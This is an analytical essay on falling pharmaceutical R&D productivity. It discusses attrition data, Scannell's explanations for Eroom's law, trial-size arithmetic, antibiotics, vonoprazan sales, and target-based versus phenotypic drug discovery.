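*The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni, 2011) examined projects on more than 28,000 compounds since 1990. It found that attrition had risen in every phase, most in Phases II and III, and linked this to a move into diseases where drugs usually fail. *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?* (Riccaboni, 2012) gives the figures by disease area. Cancer and immune drugs grew from 22 percent of projects in the 1990s to 30 percent in 2000–2007, while cardiovascular drugs shrank from 11 to 6 percent. Only 1.8 percent of the cancer and immune projects reached the market, compared with 4.9 percent of the cardiovascular projects.

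Such a shift lowers the overall success rate even if research in each area works as well as before. Suppose that in both periods, 10 percent of projects in area A succeed and 2 percent of those in area B do.

| | Projects, first period | Drugs | Projects, second period | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A (10%) | 800 | 80 | 400 | 40 |
| Area B (2%) | 200 | 4 | 600 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 84 | 1,000 | 52 |

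Overall success falls from 8.4 to 5.2 percent. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that drug research had become much worse.

It is harder to establish how much of the real decline comes from the changing mix of projects. Riccaboni calculates that projects started in a typical year between 2000 and 2004 would yield less than half as many new drugs as those from a typical year in the 1990s, and he attributes the fall to this change in mix. But if each of his eleven broad disease areas keeps its success rate and only their shares change, the average success rate falls only from 4.50 to 4.18 percent, or by 7 percent. Shifts between narrower classes may explain more of the fall, since he finds projects concentrating in fields such as obesity and Alzheimer's disease, where success is rare and sales are high. Some of the shortfall may also be delay, because a drug by then took almost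 14 years on average to go from patent to launch, and projects begun in 2000–2004 had at most 11 years before the study appeared.

Companies had reasons to accept the lower odds. A cancer or immune drug had average sales of $105m a year, compared with $46m for a cardiovascular drug. Multiplying by the chance of success gives expected sales of $1.9m a year per cancer or immune project and $2.2m per cardiovascular project. Cancer and immune projects were almost two-thirds less likely to succeed, but their expected sales were only about 15 percent lower, so a company that expected cancer drug prices to rise could sensibly have preferred cancer. Later companies also learned something from the failures. Riccaboni reports that other inventors cited the patents on failed drugs almost as often as those on successful ones.

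### The improvement after 2010

*The endless frontier?*, the 2020 follow-up by Pammolli and five new colleagues, covers 50,150 projects that began in the United States, Europe or Japan. They counted a project as failing a phase if it had not moved on within four years. (The paper's methods section defines the attrition rate as the share that passed, but its results only make sense if it is the share that failed.) Attrition was lower for phases that began in 2010–2013 than for those that began in the previous decade, and the fall was statistically significant in every phase except Phase III. Attrition in human trials nevertheless remained above its 1990s level.

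Because of the four-year limit, slow projects count as failures. Phase I became faster in the same period, so part of its improvement may reflect speed. Phase III became slower, which would have hidden some improvement there.

The most interesting result for portfolio management is the difference between types of company. These are the attrition rates for projects in the hands of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies:

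| Phase | Pharmaceutical, 2000–2009 | Pharmaceutical, 2010–2013 | Biotech, 2000–2009 | Biotech, 2010–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 87% | 85% | 90% | 82% |
| Phase I | 62% | 59% | 60% | 54% |
| Phase II | 78% | 79% | 82% | 77% |
| Phase III | 64% | 66% | 78% | 64% |

All four falls at biotech companies were statistically significant, but none of the changes at pharmaceutical companies were. Biotech companies usually have far fewer projects to choose between, so formal portfolio reviews probably don't explain most of the improvement. However, investors do some of the choosing when they decide which companies to fund.

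Companies also gave up on failing projects sooner. About 70 percent of projects that started between 2000 and 2009 ended in the same year they entered preclinical research, an increase of about 20 percent on the 1990s. Stopping at that point saves relatively little money because the expensive trials come later. Wong and colleagues found no similar change in those trials. Phase II trials were about eight months shorter for projects that then ended than for projects that advanced, while Phase III trials were about three months longer for projects that failed. Neither gap changed over the years studied.

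Other databases also show an improvement, but slightly later. Wong and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 11.2 percent in 2005 to 5.2 percent in 2013 and then rose. Wong's team dated each phase by when it ended, whereas Pammolli's team used the start date, so both may have observed the same projects. Smietana and colleagues found a recovery to 11.6 percent in 2012–2014.

Any earlier improvement in success rates may not have lasted. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) used the Biomedtracker database to compare successive periods of about ten years. The success rate from Phase I to approval fell from 10.4 percent in the first period to 9.6, then 7.9, then 6.7 percent in 2014–2023. Of the 10,954 projects in the last period, 47 percent passed Phase I, 28 percent of those passed Phase II, and 55 percent of those passed Phase III.

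The newest estimates point to little change. In April 2025, IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* reported that productivity rose in 2024 because more Phase III trials succeeded, though success in earlier phases fell, according to The Consulting Report's *IQVIA Report Reveals Key Improvements in Biopharma R&D Metrics*. A year later, Roland's *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026) reported that industry-wide success rates had not changed, although a small group of AI-assisted projects did better in Phase I. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reported that trials had also become longer and that the gaps between them had grown by three months.

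Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) measures success as the share of individual trials with positive results. Average success rose from 31 to 42 percent in a single year, but the average includes only diseases with at least 25 positive trials, so it would leave out a disease where nearly every trial failed.

### Projects with genetic support

Some drug projects are much more likely to succeed than others, and human genetics can help to identify them. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) examined 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease from Pharmaprojects. For 7.3 percent of the pairs, they found genetic studies linking the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. These pairs were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from Phase I to launch, and 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came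 from diseases caused by a fault in a single gene. The advantage was greatest in Phases II and III, where trials test whether the drug works.

Most of this genetic evidence appeared after the projects had begun, so companies could not have favoured the supported projects because of it. The timing makes the comparison fairer, but it also leaves open how much a company gains by using genetic evidence to choose projects in advance, as *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested whether genetic evidence predicts later successes and found that it does for single-gene diseases.

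Few companies had acted on this by the end of 2022, when Minikel and colleagues extracted their data. Only 4.8 percent of the pairs then in human trials had genetic support, against 4.2 percent of those companies had abandoned. If the supported pairs succeed 2.6 times as often, a rise from 4.2 to 4.8 percent would lift an overall success rate of 10 percent to about 10.1 percent. These counts leave out mutations that arise within tumours, which guide many cancer drugs. Outside cancer, genetic evidence may have greatly improved the odds for particular rare diseases, but it can hardly have changed the industry's average success rate. It could still do so, because projects that started from a genetic discovery took an average of 13 years to reach their first trial.

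Genetic support also falls well short of guaranteeing that a drug will reach the market. Marketed drugs target four of the 19 genes behind single-gene forms of type 2 diabetes. Broader population studies had linked 217 genes to the disease before 2020, but marketed drugs target only one more gene from that group.

### Better choices, easier problems or smaller markets

Good selection can lower a success rate. In the cost example from the first section, 100 drugs enter Phase I, 60 enter Phase II, 21 enter Phase III and 12 win approval. If a company learned to spot 20 of the 39 Phase II failures during Phase I, it would avoid 20 Phase II trials at $65m each, saving $1,300m, or about $108m per approved drug. Its Phase I success rate would fall from 60 to 40 percent, while its overall success rate would stay at 12 percent.

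Chancellor thinks something like this has happened, because companies now look for early signs of efficacy in Phase I. The share of projects passing that phase fell from over 75 percent in 2006–2008 to below 40 percent in 2021–2023. If companies were only catching the same failures earlier, success in Phase II should have risen, as it does in the example, from 35 to 53 percent. Instead, success fell in both Phase II and Phase III. Either the projects had become harder or the extra early stopping removed good drugs along with bad ones.

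Some recorded failures are portfolio decisions. A company that drops a sound drug to pay for a better one, for example, raises its attrition rate. Filipova and colleagues found that biological problems, mainly poor efficacy or safety, accounted for about 77 percent of failures on average. Commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons accounted for most of the rest.

Companies also choose how much risk to take. Pauly and Myers's argument about expensive projects applies to unlikely ones too. When an approved drug becomes more valuable, it becomes worth testing candidates with poorer odds, so a company's average success rate falls even if it judges candidates as well as before. A critic of Filipova and colleagues proposed that attrition is mainly an economic equilibrium of this kind. In *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova and colleagues reply that the evidence does not establish this. The argument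 still shows how a company's judgement could improve while its success rate stays the same.

A rise in success is equally ambiguous, because a company can raise its success rate by copying drugs that already work or by treating a narrower group of patients. In Wong's data, projects that used a biological marker to select patients succeeded 10.3 percent of the time, against 5.5 percent for the others. A drug for the tenth of patients who carry a marker may be more likely to pass its trials, but it can help fewer people. But rare diseases do not always offer better odds. Wong and colleagues found that projects for them succeeded 6.2 percent of the time, or 13.6 percent when cancer was excluded, compared with 20.9 percent for all non-cancer projects.

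Changes within a single disease area are better evidence about selection, because a shift in the mix of areas cannot cause them. Pammolli and colleagues (2020) found that attrition in cancer research fell significantly before human trials and in Phase I, while Phase III attrition rose for drugs that act on the nervous system. Companies could apply the same review procedures in both fields, but they knew much more about the biology of cancer and had better ways to identify the patients a drug might help.

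## Explanations from history: better existing drugs, stricter regulation and easy spending

Drug companies spent far more on each project in 2010 than in 1950, although their laboratory tools had become much cheaper to use. Scannell and colleagues (2012), who introduced Eroom's law, argued that any proposed cause must be big enough to produce a fall of about a hundredfold in research productivity, and must have kept getting worse for sixty years. A wave of mergers in the 1990s, for example, would fail this test because the decline had begun forty years earlier.

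In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes. Effective older drugs made new ones harder to sell, regulators became more cautious, and companies tried to solve their problems by spending more. The fourth cause was brute-force bias, the habit of overestimating how much molecular biology and mass screening raise the odds that a drug will work in patients. They also considered the popular idea that the easy discoveries have run out, but thought this mattered less. When Lubroth later asked Scannell whether the list still holds, he called it "broadly correct" for 1950 to 2010.

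### Competing with old drugs

The better-than-the-Beatles problem is the claim that good, cheap existing drugs lower the value of new ones and raise the standard they must meet. The name comes from an analogy with songwriters, who would struggle to make a living if every new song had to be better than the Beatles, the Beatles' records were free, and nobody ever got tired of them. Drug companies face similar competition from medicines whose patents have expired, which cost very little and usually work as well as they ever did.

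According to Scannell, the price of generics often falls to around 10 percent of the original, and since the 1980s health systems have increasingly tried them before paying for anything newer. Generics' share of US prescriptions has risen from about a third in 1994 to over 90 percent today. Companies had launched nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a new one now has to compete with many cheap generics. The problem also gets steadily worse, as the test requires, because more patents expire each year and few useful drugs are ever withdrawn.

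However, at the rate of Eroom's law, efficiency had already fallen about thirtyfold by 1994, when two-thirds of prescriptions were still for branded drugs, so cheap generics can't have caused most of that fall. The argument about price therefore applies mainly to the later decades. The argument about quality can still apply to the earlier ones, because a good drug raises the standard for new drugs even while it is under patent, since doctors won't switch to something worse.

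Cheap generics make new drugs less valuable. By Pauly and Myers's argument, this should lead companies to drop their most expensive projects, which would raise the number of drugs per dollar. The Beatles problem can therefore explain Eroom's law only if it also made projects more expensive or more likely to fail. Scannell thinks it did both, by forcing companies to prove more in their trials and by pushing them towards diseases that had resisted earlier research. The measured shift between broad disease areas accounts for only a small part of the fall in success rates, so the argument depends heavily on the cost of proving more in trials.

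### Why a small advantage needs a large trial

Halving a drug's advantage over its comparison roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to demonstrate it. Suppose a trial gives a new drug to n patients and an older treatment to another n, and then compares the two averages. Patients differ, so the averages would differ a little even if the drugs were equally good. The typical size of this chance difference is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between patients. For a 90 percent chance of a statistically significant result, the true advantage δ must be about 3.24 times as large. Solving for n gives

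n = 2 × 3.24² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 21 × (σ/δ)²

The advantage is squared, so a small change in it has a large effect. For example, patients' results on a drug for high blood pressure might vary with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit of blood pressure).

| Comparison | Advantage of the new drug | Patients needed in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 10 mmHg | about 95 |
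| A mediocre older drug | 5 mmHg | about 380 |
| A good older drug | 2 mmHg | about 2,360 |

The new drug may be equally effective in all three rows. The trial grows about 25-fold because the alternative has improved.

Trials of cholesterol drugs show the pattern. In 1994, the Scandinavian 4S trial compared simvastatin, a statin, with a placebo in 4,444 patients with heart disease and found that it cut deaths by 30 percent. By 2017, when the FOURIER trial tested a newer drug called evolocumab, doctors could not ethically leave such patients untreated, so everyone in the trial was already taking a statin. FOURIER enrolled 27,564 people and found a 15 percent reduction in a combined count of deaths from heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and related events. Detecting an effect half as large requires about four times as many patients, and FOURIER had six times as many as 4S. The comparison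 is loose, because the trials counted different events and FOURIER followed its patients for less than half as long, which also increases the number needed.

Diabetes trials grew even more. The two US trials of metformin published in 1995 had 921 patients between them, while the TECOS trial of a later drug, sitagliptin, had 14,671. Much of this growth was due to the regulator. In 2008 the FDA began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the drugs did not increase the risk of heart disease, and ruling out a small harm takes as many patients as proving a small benefit. But good existing drugs probably affected the regulator's attitude too, since it makes little sense to accept an unknown risk to the heart when metformin is cheap and works.

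Trial size is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If the cost per patient and everything else stayed the same, trials would have to become a hundred times larger, so the typical advantage would have to shrink tenfold. In the example above, it would fall from 10 mmHg to 1, and hardly anyone would develop a drug with such a small advantage. A threefold reduction is more plausible and would still make trials nine times as large.

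### A prediction about ulcer drugs

The 2012 paper made a forecast that we can now check. Scannell and his co-authors expected a class of stomach-acid drugs, the potassium-competitive acid blockers, to fail commercially because the older drugs were so good. H2 blockers have treated ulcers and heartburn since the 1970s by blocking one of the signals that trigger acid production. The proton pump inhibitors that followed are more powerful because they disable the pump that releases the acid. Both classes became cheap generics. Potassium-competitive acid blockers stop the same pump in a different way.

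Vonoprazan belongs to this third class. The forecast was wrong about this drug, which is now a substantial business. In the year to March 2026 it earned ¥143.7 billion for the Japanese company Takeda, or a little under $1 billion at ¥150 to the dollar. Takeda's *Quarterly Financial Report For the Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) reports growth of 9.9 percent and attributes it to strong demand in China and Japan.

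The American figures are more mixed. Phathom Pharmaceuticals began selling vonoprazan in the United States in late 2023, and its sales of the drug were $55.3m in 2024 and $175.1m in 2025. Phathom Pharmaceuticals' *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that sales reached $74.3m in the second quarter of 2026, up 88 percent from a year earlier. However, the company lowered its forecast for 2026 from $320–345m to $310–325m, and still made a net loss of $17.6m in that quarter.

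The same accounts show how much it costs to compete with cheap pills. Phathom expects discounts to take 55 to 59 percent of its gross sales, and insurance covered only about 64 percent of filled prescriptions. In the second quarter of 2025, the company spent $85.3m on selling and administration and had $39.5m of revenue. A year later it had cut that spending to $55.3m, which was still seven times what it spent on research.

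Vonoprazan therefore counts against the strong claim that a good generic keeps new drugs out of the market. A weaker claim could still be true, that vonoprazan would be worth more if proton pump inhibitors did not exist. Nobody can observe a market without them, but Takeda's accounts give some idea of how much generics can reduce sales. Sales of Vyvanse, its drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, fell by ¥147.4 billion in a single year, mainly because of generic copies in the United States. That drop is slightly larger than Takeda's total sales of vonoprazan.

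### Antibiotics

Antibiotics ought to be the one field where the Beatles problem goes away by itself, because bacteria evolve resistance and the old drugs gradually stop working. Potter (2026), in *Why Did Big Pharmaceutical Companies Abandon Antibiotics?*, calls this a "Red Queen's race", in which developers must keep producing new drugs to stay where they are. He cites World Health Organization estimates that resistance was associated with 4.7 million deaths in 2021, and that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to treatment.

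Large companies left antibiotic research anyway. In the 1950s every major drug company had an antibiotics research unit, but by 1990 many of the largest American ones had cut back or ended this work. Roche stopped looking for new antibiotics in 1999, five more large companies had closed or severely cut their programmes by 2002, and Pfizer shut its main antibiotic research centre in 2011. In a 2021 brief, Pew, a research charity, counted about 38 companies with antibiotics in human trials, only two of which were among the 50 largest drug companies by sales.

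Drug companies left antibiotic research partly because the old drugs still work for most patients. KHN's *As Big Pharma Loses Interest in New Antibiotics, Infections Are Only Growing* reports that this discourages investment in drugs that patients will need when the old ones fail. Resistance should create a market for new antibiotics, but doctors hold them in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them as well. *The broken market for antibiotics* (2023) quotes a press report that companies have charged 100 times as much for new antibiotics as for old generics, and that most have still sold poorly. If doctors use a new drug a thousand times less often than an old one, it brings in a tenth as much even at 100 times the price.

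Antibiotic sales can fall far short of development costs. Nature's *Why big pharma has abandoned antibiotics* gives an estimate of $1.5 billion to develop an antibiotic, against average sales of about $46m a year. At that rate, twelve years of protected sales would bring in $552m, before manufacturing and marketing costs. Tetraphase, a small company, won FDA approval for an antibiotic against resistant infections, yet its market value fell from nearly $2 billion to under $10m, according to Fortune (2019).

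Resistance thus makes antibiotics only a partial exception. It makes old antibiotics less effective, which doesn't happen to blood pressure pills, but it does so slowly and in a minority of infections. The rule that protects a new antibiotic from resistance also keeps its sales small, a problem that drugs for other diseases don't have.

### Have the easy discoveries run out?

The low-hanging fruit explanation is that researchers found the easiest drugs first and the remaining ones are harder to find. It is easy to confuse with the Beatles problem, because in both, past success makes further progress harder. The two differ in what would happen if every existing drug vanished tomorrow. If the easy discoveries have run out, researchers would still struggle to make new drugs for the remaining targets. If old drugs are the obstacle, many shelved compounds would suddenly be worth developing. Vonoprazan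 fits the Beatles account better, because chemists managed to make a good acid blocker and the doubt was about whether anyone would pay for it.

Scannell and his co-authors give less weight to the low-hanging fruit explanation because many opportunities seem to remain. The number of possible chemical compounds is practically infinite, as Scannell points out, and many targets still have no drug that acts on them. He adds that ideas for treating Alzheimer's disease are easy to propose, but finding out in human trials which of them are any good is hard. The explanation can also become circular, because any drug already found can look easy in retrospect, and without a separate measure of difficulty the theory fits any outcome.

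Defenders can reasonably reply that an untried target is only an opportunity if acting on it helps patients, and nobody knows how many untried targets would pass that test. Bloom and colleagues also found a similar decline in chip research. Chip makers don't answer to a drug regulator, so this suggests that research generally tends to get harder.

Antibiotics may be the best evidence for this side. Asimov Press' *Antibiotics Are an Economic Failure* reports that researchers discovered 28 of the 38 major groups between the 1940s and the 1970s. New groups were already becoming rare before most of the large-company departures that Potter lists, which suggests that discovery had become harder and that poor sales were not the only cause of the drought. Potter also quotes David Shlaes, a physician and former drug executive, who wrote in 2010 that the science of finding new antibiotics is "exceedingly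 challenging" as well as badly paid. This evidence is weakened by the fact that many companies had quietly reduced their antibiotic research by 1990, which would also lead to fewer discoveries.

Scannell treats the explanations as compatible. In his account, success in one disease uses up the commercial opportunity there and moves research to diseases where the earlier methods work less well. Someone who looked only at the industry's totals would see discoveries getting harder and might conclude that no easy drugs were left to find, when companies had moved away from them.

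### Stricter regulators

Until 1962, a US company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The Kefauver-Harris Amendment required evidence of efficacy from well-controlled studies. Scannell's cautious-regulator explanation is that each drug scandal leads to tighter requirements, as thalidomide did, and that regulators rarely loosen them afterwards.

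Regulation can explain the steady decline only if the rules kept tightening. A single law would have caused a sudden drop and then a new, lower level, but efficiency was already falling before 1962 and fell at a similar rate long afterwards. Even a series of laws does not easily explain how large the decline was. Requiring two large trials instead of one would double the cost of the final phase, and regulators would have had to make a change that drastic about once every nine years to account for the decline.

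The 1990s offer a partial test of the regulation explanation, because the FDA became faster for a while. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, who worked through a backlog of applications. Approvals jumped in the middle of the decade, and the number of drugs approved per dollar rose for a few years. So the regulator can affect this ratio, but clearing the backlog only shifted the approval dates of drugs that companies had already developed. The decline resumed once the backlog was gone.

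HIV drugs contributed to the same upturn. Patients campaigned for faster access, and the FDA agreed. It approved the first HIV drug, AZT, in 1987 after a trial of 282 patients, which ended early because 19 people taking the placebo had died, compared with one taking AZT. Later HIV drugs also moved quickly, and by 1997 some observers were celebrating a return to the golden age of medicine.

This shows what a willing regulator can do in an emergency, but the other explanations predict the same result. There was no existing treatment to beat, and the effect was so large that a small trial could detect it. Even if the agency had been equally willing to hurry a slightly better statin, the company would still have needed thousands of patients to show that it was better.

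More recent evidence also suggests that regulatory caution is not the main constraint. The FDA now makes many exceptions to its usual requirements and approves some drugs without a Phase III trial. If strict standards had been the main cause of the decline, this flexibility should have raised efficiency, but efficiency has stayed roughly flat. This evidence is weak, because many of the exceptions are for rare diseases and cancers, and standards for common diseases may not have changed much.

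Regulators can also raise costs by being slow to explain their requirements. Clinical Leader (2020) lists the FDA's delay in publishing guidance for antibiotic trials among the reasons large companies left the field, along with high development costs and weak sales. A company that doesn't know which trial the agency will accept may run the wrong one and then have to pay for another.

In the Lubroth interview, Scannell said that he might now rename this cause, because the old name seems to blame the regulator for wider social expectations. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as what he calls "experimental material". He thinks this may have been extremely productive, since researchers could quickly see what a compound did in people, but almost nobody would want to go back to it. Some of the efficiency was therefore lost to protecting the safety and consent of people in trials,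 which a count of approvals per dollar does not measure.

### Easy spending

The remaining cause is what Scannell calls the "throw money at it" tendency, the habit of responding to problems by adding people and budget. He attributes it to high returns until about 2000, which put companies under little pressure to economise, and to the status that came with a large research budget. Companies also had a sensible motive to spend heavily on a promising new target, because the first to reach the market may take most of the sales and more spending could get them there a few months sooner. If all competitors do this, the industry spends much more and gets about the same number of drugs.

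This fits the industry's totals, since spending rose sharply while approvals held steady, but the habit can't fully explain the fall in drugs per dollar. Extra spending lowers that ratio only if it produces fewer drugs per dollar than earlier spending did, and something else must explain why it would.

If much of the money was wasted, companies should be able to cut their budgets and lose few drugs. This is hard to test because approvals depend on work that began about ten years earlier. A company that cuts research spending by 30 percent will report 43 percent more drugs per dollar almost at once (1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43), even if it cut its most promising projects. The resulting drop in approvals would not appear for years.

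Many companies looked for savings after returns fell, and Scannell told Lubroth that the tendency has "probably changed a bit". Even so, the industry's total spending appears to have roughly doubled since 2010.

High US prices drew so much of the money into cancer research that Scannell compares it to a gold rush. By 2018, around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials. With so many candidates sharing a limited set of targets, he suspects that the average company earns little from cancer research and that failure rates have risen. He hasn't seen a proper analysis of those returns, so this part of his argument is still a guess.

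Antibiotics show what can happen when companies do cut back. The large ones avoided a business that was losing money, and small companies took over more than 95 percent of the products in development. Over 70 percent of the companies still in the field had never brought a product to market. Clinical Leader describes four small companies whose antibiotics won FDA approval. Two went bankrupt, one sold itself for very little and the last was struggling to survive. Leaving was probably the right decision for a large company's shareholders, but it did not make antibiotic research more productive.

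### What a portfolio committee could change

A committee at one company can choose which diseases to work on, but it can't remove generic drugs from the market, repeal the 1962 law or make biology easier. It could avoid diseases that already have good, cheap treatments and look for drugs with large effects, since a drug with twice the advantage needs about a quarter as many patients in its trials. But other companies can see the same opportunities. If they all move into the few diseases with high prices and no good generics, they will crowd those diseases as they did cancer, and each committee's reasonable decision will make the others' projects worth less.

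A portfolio committee usually can't fix overspending on its own, even though this looks like the easiest of these problems for managers to fix, because the committee only divides a budget that someone else has set. A committee that must spend $1 billion will fund its twentieth-best project even if that project is poor. Takeda is an example of a company whose senior managers were willing to spend less. In October 2025 it ended all its research on cell therapy after a portfolio review, and wrote off ¥58.2 billion on one set of these projects. It said it would put more money into programmes that could reach patients sooner, but its total research spending still fell by 7.4 percent that year.

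Even a committee that is free to leave money unspent needs to know which projects are worth funding. Large effects are easier to detect in trials, but the committee has to estimate a drug's effect before the large trials begin, from tests in cells, animals and a few patients. The accuracy of its estimates depends on the quality of those early tests.

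## Mass screening and the evidence from how drugs were found

In the 1990s drug companies rebuilt their early research to test far more compounds, but the share of drugs that worked in patients did not rise. Scannell and colleagues blamed this partly on brute-force bias, the industry's excessive faith in molecular biology and mass screening. The bias can't have started Eroom's law, because mass screening was only beginning in 1990, and by then efficiency, falling at the usual rate, had already dropped about 22-fold. But it might explain why much cheaper tools failed to stop the decline.

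The tools did become cheaper. Kannt and Wieland (2016) point out in *Managing risks in drug discovery* that the first human genome took more than ten years and $3 billion to sequence, whereas by 2016 sequencing one took a few days and about $1,000. If a shortage of genomic data had been the main obstacle, the number of new drugs per dollar should have risen sharply.

### From a thousand compounds to a million

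Until the 1980s, a typical team made and tested about a thousand compounds over five years. The chemists made a few variants of a promising compound, ran several tests on them, often in animals, and used the results to decide what to make next.

The stomach-acid drugs called H2 blockers came out of work like this in the early 1970s. Brian Warrington, a chemist who later co-wrote the 2012 paper, worked on them with the pharmacologist James Black. As Scannell recalls in Lubroth's interview, the team improved some of its compounds by testing them in live animals, where it could measure stomach acid, the compound's path through the body and its side effects at once. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds. But if a change strengthened a compound's effect on acid and also made it toxic, the chemist would find out straight away.

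Black did not need to know what his targets were made of. For his earlier heart drugs, the beta blockers, he tested compounds on guinea pig heart tissue. Pharmacologists at the time inferred that a receptor existed from how different tissues responded to different compounds.

Gene cloning changed this in the mid-1980s, because a company could now make one human protein in bulk and test compounds on it alone. By the late 1990s a typical project went like this:

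1. Biologists choose a protein that they believe drives a disease.
2. Robots test about a million stored compounds on the protein and record which ones bind to it or block it.
3. Chemists keep the most potent hits and make variants that bind more tightly.
4. The team runs cheap laboratory tests of solubility, absorption and breakdown in the liver, and drops the compounds that do badly.
5. The remaining compounds go into animals with a version of the disease, and the best of them into patients.

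Before mass screening, a team could weigh potency, absorption and side effects together each time it chose its next compound. Under mass screening, a compound had to pass each test before moving to the next, and the tests whose conditions were most like those in a patient came last.

A company's library of a million compounds contains only a thousand or so types, since many of the compounds are close relatives. Estimates of the number of possible types of drug-like compound run from 10²⁶ to 10⁶², so even on the lowest estimate the library covers about one type in 10²³. *Algorithm-driven, phenotype-directed bioactive molecular discovery*, a 2026 paper on automated chemistry, attributes the limited variety of known compounds partly to chemists' reliance on a small number of dependable reactions.

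The older teams explored even less of this space, but they could use each result to decide where to look next. A mass screen tests only compounds that somebody chose to store years earlier. It can still find a starting point that no chemist would have thought of, which matters for proteins with no known drug to copy. Before the 1980s, for instance, chemists had few compounds that blocked kinases, a family of enzymes that drive many cancers.

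### How a potency filter loses useful compounds

Potency is the easiest property to measure in a mass screen, but it is only one of the properties that determine whether a drug works. Suppose that two compounds are alike except in potency and in how well the body absorbs them. (A nanomolar, or nM, is a unit of concentration.)

| | Compound A | Compound B |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration that blocks half of the target | 1 nM | 20 nM |
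| Share of a swallowed dose that reaches the blood | 1% | 60% |
| Relative dose needed (concentration ÷ share) | 100 | 33 |

Compound A is 20 times as potent as B, but a patient would need three times as much of it. A filter that keeps only compounds below 10 nM discards B before anyone has measured its absorption. Chemists can then try to improve A, but the features that make a compound bind tightly, such as a large and greasy structure, often also make it dissolve poorly. Scannell told Lubroth that early target-based teams produced potent compounds with so many other faults that later work could not fix them.

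Tighter binding sometimes makes a drug worse. *How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) examined how newly approved drugs act on their targets and found that binding alone was rarely enough to produce a useful effect. One of its examples is memantine, an Alzheimer's drug that blocks a channel in nerve cells only after the channel has opened, and leaves it quickly. Phencyclidine would rank above memantine on tightness of binding, but it stays in the same channel much longer and causes hallucinations.

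### Why managers and investors liked the new process

The same procedure worked for almost any protein, so a company could divide it into stages and give each stage a target for speed and cost. A research director could report how many compounds the robots had tested that month much more easily than he could report that a chemist understood a problem better. Scannell complains that much writing on research productivity treats drug discovery as manufacturing, with cycle times and units of output, when it consists mainly of decisions.

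A named target also made a project easier to explain to outsiders. A friend of Scannell's prepared detailed maps of biological pathways for a portfolio committee at a medium-sized drug company. Someone told him to reduce them to three or four boxes and a couple of arrows, or the board would never approve the project. *measuring drug target success*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that anyone who tries to advance a drug without a proposed mechanism will lose all credibility, although many drugs work differently from how their developers supposed.

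Patents gave companies another reason to focus on new compounds. A company can patent a compound, but it struggles to keep the benefit of a better disease model to itself. Once early results in patients show that a mechanism works, rivals can develop their own compounds that target it without having paid for the model. Scannell argues that companies therefore invest too much in new chemistry and too little in finding out whether it is likely to help patients.

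### Iniparib

The cancer drug iniparib shows how far a project can advance on a plausible explanation of how a drug works. Its developers presented it as a blocker of PARP, an enzyme that helps cells repair their DNA. Some tumours already repair DNA badly, so blocking PARP should kill them while sparing healthy cells. A Phase II trial tested iniparib in 123 women with triple-negative breast cancer, a form that lacks the three proteins other treatments depend on. Median survival was 12.3 months for those who took iniparib with chemotherapy, against 7.7 months for those on chemotherapy alone.

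Sanofi then ran a Phase III trial with 519 patients, which showed no significant improvement in survival. Laboratory studies later found that iniparib hardly blocks PARP in living cells and instead attaches to many unrelated proteins, so the trial had not tested the theory behind it. The theory was sound for some cancers, and in 2014 the FDA approved olaparib, which does block PARP. A committee that took iniparib's failure as evidence against the target would have made a second mistake. Checking what the compound did in cells would have cost very little compared with either trial.

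The published biology behind a target can be unreliable too. Kannt and Wieland cite a review of 57 projects at a drug company, whose own results seriously disagreed with the published ones in more than two-thirds of the projects. In another review, researchers could reproduce the main findings of only six out of 53 landmark cancer studies. Kannt and Wieland warn that "reproducibility" has no agreed definition, so these figures are rough. Still, if a company screens a million compounds against a protein that has nothing to do with the disease, it will find potent hits, but none that treat the disease.

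### Counting where new drugs came from

Swinney and Anthony traced the 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008 back to their discovery, which provides one test of the case against target-based research. They concentrated on first-in-class drugs, which act in a way that no earlier drug did. Of the 50 that were small molecules, 17 came from target-based research and 28 from phenotypic screening, which looks for a useful effect on cells, tissues or animals without choosing a protein first. The result was striking because companies had been putting most of their effort into target-based research.

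Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann, researchers at the drug company Novartis, extended the period to 2013 and reached the opposite conclusion. They traced 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs to target-based research and 33 to work that began without a target.

| Count | Period | Target-based | Began without a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony, small molecules | 1999–2008 | 17 | 28 |
| Eder and colleagues, small molecules | 1999–2013 | 45 | 32 |
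| Eder and colleagues, all drugs | 1999–2013 | 78 | 33 |

Much of the gap comes from biologics. Eder and colleagues counted nearly all of them as target-based, while Swinney and Anthony put them in a separate category. Without biologics, the lead for target-based research shrinks to 45 against 32.

The two teams also meant different things by phenotypic screening. Eder and colleagues used the term only for tests of large numbers of mostly random compounds, and found that only eight drugs came from such tests. Another 25 started from a compound with a known effect. Varenicline, for example, which helps people stop smoking, derives from a plant substance known since 1912 to act like nicotine. So the data suggest that a company can do well without a target, but they give little support for building a large phenotypic screening laboratory.

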